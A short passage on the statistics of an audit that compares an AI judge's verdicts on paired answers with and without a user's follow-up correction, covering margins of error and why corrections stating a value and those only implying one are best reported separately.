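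Comparing the judge's verdicts with and without the follow-up can be more precise because both sets of verdicts cover the same pairs of answers. Suppose the corrected answer wins 116 times when the judge sees the follow-up and 50 times when it doesn't, a difference of 33 percentage points. If the follow-up changed 76 verdicts in favor of the corrected answer and ten against it, the margin of error would be about eight points. An effect as large as the one Liu and colleagues found would be easy to detect.

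These margins account only for chance. If most of the 200 corrections came from articulate volunteers who gave their reasons, the audit would probably overstate how well the system handles a message like "That is not how I see it". The researcher should therefore report results separately for corrections that state a value and those that only imply one, even though the margin for each group will be wider.
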